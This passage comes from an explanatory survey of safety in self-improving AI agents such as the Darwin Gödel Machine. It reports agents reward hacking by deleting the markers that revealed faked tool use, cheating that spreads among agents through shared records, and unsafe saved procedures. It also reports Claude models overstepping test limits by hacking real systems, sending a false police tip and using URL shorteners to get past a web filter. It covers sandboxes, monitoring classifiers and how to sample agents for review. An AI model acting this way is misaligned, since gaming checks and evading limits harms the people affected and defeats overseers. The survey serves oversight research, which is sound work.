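The archive comparison used search components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. In all 22 unsafe histories, the archive already contained a correct program, but an unsafe one had a higher old score. Running current tests identified the correct program without any new code. In a related experiment, applying current tests only to the programs chosen for further editing did not help, because the unsafe program continued to run.

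Failures could persist even when the permission rules stayed the same. If the current program has already failed, a rule that keeps it until a replacement passes leaves a known danger running. Editing the founder instead of the failed program often helped because the language model did not have to undo the mistake first. The advantage was small for the stronger models, which could usually repair the failed program directly.

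Programs could stay safe and keep some of their improvements. Those that were fully tested, or were returned to an older version that passed current tests, ended fully correct and cost over 43 percent less to run on average than the founder, not counting the cost of testing.

These results assume a correct founder, reliable tests and a language model that does not change. Developers of real agents can keep old versions and retest them, but they seldom have one that they know to be correct. Even in the experiment, where all 48 programs passed the original tests after 60 edits with updated scores, new combinations of events exposed unsafe behavior in three of them. When a different rule change made every stored program invalid, the only safe choice was to pause until a repair passed the tests.

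### Faster search toward the wrong target

Better tests matter more as search becomes more effective. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a version of this in a simple model of evolution. Individuals choose between two actions. In each generation, the first action succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the second does. Let f be the fraction that choose the first. The population grows fastest in the long run when f = p, and any other choice reduces its growth by

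R(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

An agent improves f by generating n variants. Each variant moves a random fraction of the way toward a target, and an evaluator keeps the closest one. The agent then learns a little more in the same direction.

By the theorem, if the evaluator's target is q instead of p, the agent's error measured against q shrinks exponentially, and faster with more variants. Its true loss approaches R(q), which is greater than zero and does not depend on n. More search therefore leads the agent to the wrong behavior sooner and cannot correct the target.

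For example, let p = 0.6, let the agent start at f = 0.4, and let the evaluator's target be wrongly set to q = 0.7. The true loss starts at 0.081, drops to zero if the behavior reaches 0.6, and ends at 0.023. The evaluator's score improves throughout, even after the true loss starts to rise. The true loss still ends lower than it began, so the theorem does not imply that optimizing a faulty score always does net harm.

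Lo and Zhao also include a second group that already has the correct behavior and never changes. It eventually outgrows the misled group, because growth depends on real success rather than on the evaluator. In the long run, the population's loss shrinks at a rate of 2R(q) per generation. With q = 0.7, the loss takes about 51 generations to fall by a factor of ten. With a smaller mistake, q = 0.55, it takes about 226, because the correct group has less of an advantage.

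Real systems only partly meet these assumptions. A benchmark that nobody revises is like a fixed wrong target, but people can improve a benchmark once they notice a problem. Actual search also produces many useless variants, whereas every variant in the model moves toward the target. The hardest assumption to meet is that a correct group exists and competes on real results, since a developer may have no such system. Lo and Zhao illustrate their argument with the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its markers. The example fits their general point, although the agent found a trick suddenly rather than approaching a wrong target gradually.

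### Whether an isolated system can stay safe

In the model, outside selection eventually corrects the error. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a group of AI agents cannot continuously evolve itself, remain completely isolated with no outside correction, and stay safe all at once.

In their model, an ideal distribution of outputs represents human standards of safety. The group is isolated if its next state depends only on its current state and chance, with no new information about those standards. In each round, the agents generate N samples and then all retrain on them. If a safe behavior has probability s, it is missing from all the samples with probability

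(1 − s)ᴺ.

A sample of 1,000 outputs will almost certainly include a behavior that normally appears once in 100 outputs, but it will miss one that appears once in 1,000 about 37 percent of the time. When the sample misses a behavior, retraining has no examples of it, so the behavior may become even rarer.

The proof depends on two main assumptions. The first, that safe outputs form a limited part of all possible outputs, is reasonable. The second is that retraining makes a behavior less likely on average, apart from a small error term, when neither that behavior nor anything similar appears in the samples. This is less certain, because training a neural network on one kind of text can affect its behavior on others in either direction. The theorem also begins at a stage when an important safe behavior has already become rare, and Wang and colleagues do not prove that every isolated group reaches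 that stage. In their formal corollary, they state that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety, which is a weaker claim than the impossibility they announce in the abstract.

Wang and colleagues also use a more general result, that an isolated system cannot gain information about the human standard. But the inequality they prove allows the amount of information to stay the same. A group could keep a frozen copy of its original model and compare every update with it, which is similar to a remedy they suggest. This would require no new information from outside, although it would limit how far the group could evolve.

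Their experiment supports the prediction of decline, but only for one small model, Qwen3-8B. Over 20 rounds of one kind of self-training, the average harmfulness of its answers to an attack rose from 3.6, which was already quite unsafe, to 4.1 on a five-point scale. A version that changed its memory instead of its weights became vulnerable more slowly, but its accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell faster.

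Few current systems are isolated in this sense. People chose the model and benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine and read its code changes. Wang and colleagues' main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but people set up those agents and can give them instructions. The result is more relevant to proposed AI societies that would improve without human data or supervision.

### How cheating spreads between agents

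In some of the Moltbook examples, agents endorse and extend one another's bad ideas. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a similar effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the predictions and analysis before collecting the data.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited writing code specially for the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the test's wrong answer for that one input.

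Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Some of the difference could be because the cheats in this experiment came from the teammates themselves, and so may have appeared more often on problems where cheating was easier.

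Another experiment avoided this difficulty by controlling the contents of the record. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect is large, but for Luna it is smaller than the difference between 4 and 94 percent suggests.

Luna's high starting rate of cheating probably came from a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence alone, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Agents may have taken the sentence as permission, although it did not cancel the rule against cheating.

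Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Seeing a cheat gives an agent a working method and apparent permission to use it, and rejection removes only the permission. A warning from an honest agent worked if it came early. When the record carried no verdict on the cheat, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

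Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw the code of six neighbors, with no labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents cheated 44 percent of the time if they had a cheating neighbor and 2 percent of the time otherwise.

The spread depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every experiment used the same kind of programming problem, so the rates may not apply to other work.

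### Imitation and inheritance

Cheating spread by imitation in Vaid's experiments, because the agents could read one another's work. Their weights stayed fixed, and they did not evolve. To be inherited, a behavior must survive in something that a later agent starts with, such as the model's weights, a saved memory, a tool or a program in an archive. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) draws a related distinction between an agent that drifts because breaking rules earns it rewards and a group in which rule-breaking spreads by imitation.

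In Vaid's experiments on new problems, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39 and 32 percent.

Saved skills can carry unsafe behavior into much later tasks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of tasks and erased everything between tasks except a library of written procedures. In one example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address and save it as the team's standard method. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts on a new computer, and the agent sets up the same leak. The later request is harmless, and the agent would handle it safely without the saved procedure.

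The team tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills. All 21 saved unsafe procedures, and 15 caused harm in a new session with only harmless tasks. The researchers had planted malicious tasks earlier in each series, so the experiment measures whether unsafe procedures persist after an attack, not whether ordinary work causes misevolution. For one of the agents, checking skills both when it saved them and when it reused them reduced harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent.

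If a system saves the shared record or trains on it, agents could inherit a cheat they would otherwise only imitate, and clearing the conversation would no longer remove it. Vaid did not test whether an accepted cheat that enters a shared memory or training set would have a lasting effect.

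## The precautions laboratories take and how well they work

A laboratory can restrict what a self-changing agent can do, or it can check for misbehavior afterward. Most researchers who evolved programs in the 1990s and 2000s relied on checking afterward, because a simulated creature that cheated could waste their time but could hardly hurt anyone. Thomas Ray was an early exception. He confined Tierra's organisms to a virtual machine so that they could not run directly on real processors. Coding agents need restrictions more than Sims's creatures did, because they can run commands on a real computer and sometimes reach the internet.

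### From laboratory habits to safety sections

The stories that Lehman and colleagues collected contain practical advice, mostly by example. Krcah watched the creatures he was evolving to jump and saw that they were falling over instead. GenProg's developers distrusted a sudden run of perfect scores and read the programs behind them. Weimer, one of those developers, recommended running useless programs through the tests before starting a search, as an adversary might.

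Lehman and colleagues compare evolution to a genie that grants wishes exactly as worded. They hope their stories will teach practitioners how common such obstacles are and how to overcome them. The precautions laboratories take mainly protect the experiment's result. They also spread by word of mouth, so a newcomer without experienced colleagues might never learn them, and outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory follows them.

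Written precautions became more common once language models began to run code. The AI Scientist's developers acknowledged in their 2024 paper that the system had very little sandboxing of its own. They advised users to run it in a container (an isolated software environment), to block internet access except for the service it uses to search the literature, and to limit its storage. Some of these measures addressed problems that had already occurred, such as the run that filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

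A year later, the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the coding agent that rewrites its own program, included a safety section in its main text, further discussion in an appendix and an ethics statement. Zhang and colleagues write there that they are confident their work was never unsafe, but that scaled-up versions could be.

### Restrictions on the Darwin Gödel Machine

All the DGM's agents ran and rewrote themselves inside sandboxes and could not modify the host computer. A sandbox is meant to prevent a program from spreading or doing damage outside the experiment, and it works as long as the agent can't find a flaw or gap in it. Zhang and colleagues report no escapes, but they also don't describe deliberately trying to provoke one, so their experience reveals little about how well the sandbox would contain a more capable agent.

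Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* provides somewhat better evidence. It describes an automated search for escapes in transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The search found no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox software to reach something outside. For these models, at least, the setup was a weaker point than the software. The search found several sandboxes with configuration mistakes that models had used, although no outside system was compromised as a result.

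Each run of a DGM agent also had a strict time limit, which prevents endless loops and keeps an agent from using up the laboratory's computing resources. Earlier failures suggest that such a limit works only if it counts elapsed time, because GenProg's sleeping programs used no processor time, and is set in a program the agent can't edit, because the AI Scientist extended its own limit. Even then, it doesn't prevent harm the agent does before time runs out.

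The ethics statement mentions limited network access, and Sakana AI describes strict limits on web access, but neither lists the addresses the agents could reach. At least one connection had to stay open because the agents' language models ran on their providers' servers. Restricting the rest can prevent an agent from acting on outside systems or downloading malicious tools. It also protects the SWE-bench score, because the benchmark uses real problems from open-source projects and an agent that could browse freely might look up a project's published fix.

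The narrow scope of the project was another safeguard. Agents could change only their own Python code, and the search scored them only on coding benchmarks. The language model and the process that chose parents and maintained the archive stayed fixed, so an agent could not retrain its model or rewrite the rules of selection. The scope put a weaker limit on what the agents themselves could become, because Python can express any computation.

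Zhang and colleagues imposed two of these limits mainly because of cost, though both also made the system easier to control. They say they kept the search process fixed because their computing budget was limited, and left retraining the model for later work because it would have been expensive and complicated. A laboratory with more money would not have that reason to keep the limits, and Zhang and colleagues list removing them as promising future research.

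The team also did not use the evolved agents for real software development. This prevents harm to outside users during the study but postpones the question of whether the agents are safe to use. For the public release, Zhang and colleagues promised to leave out components that grant elevated access to a computer and to make sandboxing the default. They discourage running the agents without a sandbox. These precautions should reduce accidents among people who follow the instructions, but anyone with the code can turn off the default. The paper does not measure how well either precaution works.

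### Records that reveal a failure afterward

The DGM's archive records the lineage of every agent, including each code change and test result. This record doesn't prevent harmful changes by itself, but researchers who read it can find where one entered, see which descendants inherited it and go back to an earlier version.

Sakana AI writes that self-modification took place "under human supervision", but according to the paper, the system evaluated proposed changes without any human intervention. Both statements can be true if people monitored the runs and read changes but did not have to approve them. In that case, human review serves to detect failures, and any protection it gives depends on how soon somebody reads the faulty change.

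The clearest evidence of how well these precautions work comes from the agent that got a perfect score because it stopped writing the markers used to detect made-up tool use. Telling the agent to leave the markers alone and hiding the scoring code did not prevent this, and the team found the change only afterward, in the agent's lineage. Sakana AI says the lineage made it possible to catch such behavior quickly, and that more work is needed to stop models from attempting it. Neither the company nor the paper reports how long detection took or what share of the changes people read. It is therefore hard to judge how much weight to give the statement by Zhang and colleagues that they found no malicious behavior.

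Charles Ofria used lineages to prevent a failure by automatically removing organisms that would have replicated faster than their ancestors. His system only had to check replication rates, but no formula can detect every way of tampering with evidence.

An automatic check might still have caught this particular case. The agent's own program wrote the markers, so a change to that program could remove them. If the researchers had also recorded each tool request as it arrived from the language model's provider, before it reached the agent's program, a request without a matching marker would have exposed the change immediately. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a related way to keep safety principles in place, using a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

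### Network limits and real websites

The DGM experiments provide almost no evidence about what happens when a network limit fails. Anthropic published several reports on this in 2026, after its models acted on outside systems during tests. Those models used tools and faced restrictions much like those of a self-improving coding agent, although they were not evolving.

The most serious cases involved cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A short program that tried to contact an outside address from inside the test environment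 could have revealed the mistake before the model started.

In another case, the testers left the internet connection open on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and affected real people and organizations. This rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the task called for hacking and the testers had disabled the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. The result is still a strong argument against relying on a model to stay within a simulation it can leave. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

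More ordinary tasks also led to problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups the examples into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

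The shortened addresses are the most relevant to laboratory precautions because they defeated a limit in Claude's own tool. A shortener creates a new address that redirects to the original. For example, a filter that checks only the address an agent requests may allow the short address, even though it redirects to a page the filter would have blocked. A stricter filter would check every address along the way, or allow only a fixed list of sites and refuse redirects to any others.

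*Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that two months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Even prompt transcript review could not have undone the tip, but blocking the test environment from submitting forms to outside sites would have prevented it.

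Anthropic says that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. Its report is a collection of examples, so like the anecdotes about digital evolution, it can't establish how often such actions occur. Still, the company responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This is a much firmer precaution than a filter, provided that somebody checks that the connection is closed. However, the evaluations no longer measure how models behave on the live web, and the change does not cover internal use, where some of the unintended actions took place.

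Anthropic has also trained a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to recognize when another model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. If the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The system can stop only the actions that the classifier recognizes, and an agent submitting an ordinary-looking form might not look like it is trying to escape.

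### How many descendants to read

The time needed to read records grows with the size of the search. The experiment with the markers ran for 150 iterations, so a small team could have read every code change. If a larger search produced 10,000 agents and each took 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours, and the team would have to choose which ones to read.

Suppose it chooses at random. If a fraction p of the agents cheat and a reviewer reads n of them, the chance of missing every cheat is about

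(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of agents cheat and a reviewer reads a random sample of 20, the chance of finding no cheating is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the reviewer has to read 59 agents. The number rises to 299 if 1 percent cheat, and to 2,995 if one in a thousand do. For this threshold, the required sample is about three divided by the rate of cheating.

These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognizes every cheat. The agent that removed its markers described the change in a code comment as a switch to a structured format, which a tired reviewer might accept. If a reviewer recognizes only half of the cheats, the effective rate falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the required sample doubles to 119.

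Reviewers are also much more likely to find an inherited cheat if they read complete programs instead of only the latest change to each, though reading changes is quicker. Suppose that one modification introduces a cheat and 50 of 1,000 agents carry it, the first agent and 49 descendants. A random sample of 59 complete programs has about a 95 percent chance of including one with the cheat. A random sample of 59 changes has only a 5.9 percent chance of including the modification that introduced it, because the other 49 agents inherited the cheat without changing that part of the code. Once reviewers find a cheat, they can trace the lineage back to the original modification and forward to every agent that may have inherited it.

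Random sampling doesn't use the score, the most useful clue. A specification exploit spreads because it scores well, so exploits should be more common among the highest scorers than in the whole population. Suppose 100 of 2,000 agents cheat, and 50 of the cheats get a perfect score, as do 19 of the 1,900 honest agents. Cheats would then make up about 72 percent of the perfect scorers, compared with 5 percent of the population.

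| | Cheating | Honest | Share that cheat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All agents | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Perfect scores | 50 | 19 | 72% |

A reviewer who reads three of the 69 perfect scorers, chosen at random, has about a 2 percent chance of finding no cheats. The advantage of checking the top scorers first depends on how much cheating raises scores, but the general reasoning is sound. They are also the most urgent to check, because the search is more likely to breed from them and researchers are more likely to report or use them.

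The DGM experiment fits this pattern. The agent without markers had the highest score in its run, so a reviewer who started with the top scores would have read it first. A random sample of 20 of the 150 agents would have had only a 13 percent chance of including it. Its history was also suspicious, since it had reached a perfect score after only two modifications.

Reading only the top scorers would miss other failures. Invented test logs probably lowered the scores of the DGM's agents. Ofria's organisms had to avoid looking fast during his test to survive. A program that sends unwanted email may have an ordinary score. A sensible review would therefore start with the highest scores and the largest improvements over a parent, then add a random sample of the rest.

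Even a large random sample will probably miss very rare events. After its four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. If each incident had filled one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them. The company instead searched all the transcripts automatically for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This left 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

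An earlier search had missed one of the four incidents. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The AI agent used to find these transcripts had overlooked a set that also involved internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. The missing incident was not among the original 141,000 transcripts, so sampling more of them would not have found it. The wider search used a Claude model to review other Claude models, and it may overlook the same things they do.

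### What three projects have published

Clune worked on the DGM and the AI Scientist before co-founding Recursive Superintelligence, but the three projects' public statements about precautions vary widely in how detailed they are.

| Precaution | Darwin Gödel Machine | AI Scientist | Recursive, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Used for all agents | Advised for users, little built in | Not described |
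| Time and storage | Strict time and resource limits | Time limit built in, storage limit advised | Not described |
| Network | Limited access | Advised blocking all but literature search | Not described |
| Scope | Agent's own code, two coding benchmarks | A small codebase for each topic | First results limited to three benchmarks |
| Record of changes | Full lineage | Not part of the sandboxing advice | Not described |
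| Checks on results | People read code changes | Advised treating papers as hints to follow up | Checks improvements for reward hacking |
| Use and release | No real deployment, sandbox on by default | Advised labeling AI-written papers | Not described |

"Not described" means that neither Clune's essay on the risks nor Recursive's short description of itself mentions the precaution. Recursive may still use it, because sandboxes are ordinary engineering practice and people who worked on the DGM know the reasons for the other precautions.

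Recursive's published statements about safety mostly describe its intentions. In the announcement of its computing deal with Amazon, the company describes its product as AI that experiments on how to "safely improve itself". Clune's promise to expand safety work as needed doesn't specify who will decide what is needed, or how. The check for reward hacking is more concrete, and it addresses a failure that has repeatedly embarrassed researchers in the field. But it protects the company's results, and an agent could pass it and still send something it shouldn't over the network.

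The AI Scientist's column has a different weakness, which is that much of it is advice. Users had to set up the protection themselves, and the developers could not ensure that they did. The DGM's developers applied their precautions to their own experiments and described them in a paper that other researchers can examine. Their account is the most complete of the three, although it includes no test of the sandbox, no estimate of how many instances of cheating a reviewer would miss and no outside audit.

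### Whether anyone requires these precautions

The field appears to have no rule requiring researchers to sandbox an evolving agent, record its lineage or have people review its changes. Zhang and colleagues describe their safeguards in detail but cite no such rule. They affirm only that they followed the general code of ethics of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Some journal or society may still have a specific requirement, but such a thorough ethics statement would have been a natural place to mention one.

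The Association for Computing Machinery, which sponsors the main conference on evolutionary computation, publishes a general code for computing professionals. In the 2018 version, it asks them to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently during use or not deploy it at all. This advice suits self-changing agents well, but it doesn't cover what a laboratory should do during an experiment. Sheth and colleagues proposed more specific safeguards for open-ended systems, but these appear in a position paper and are not binding.

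The DGM's precautions therefore seem to have been largely voluntary, and so was the decision to publish them. A laboratory that neither took such precautions nor published any might face objections from reviewers, but it would probably not be breaking any rule specific to the field.
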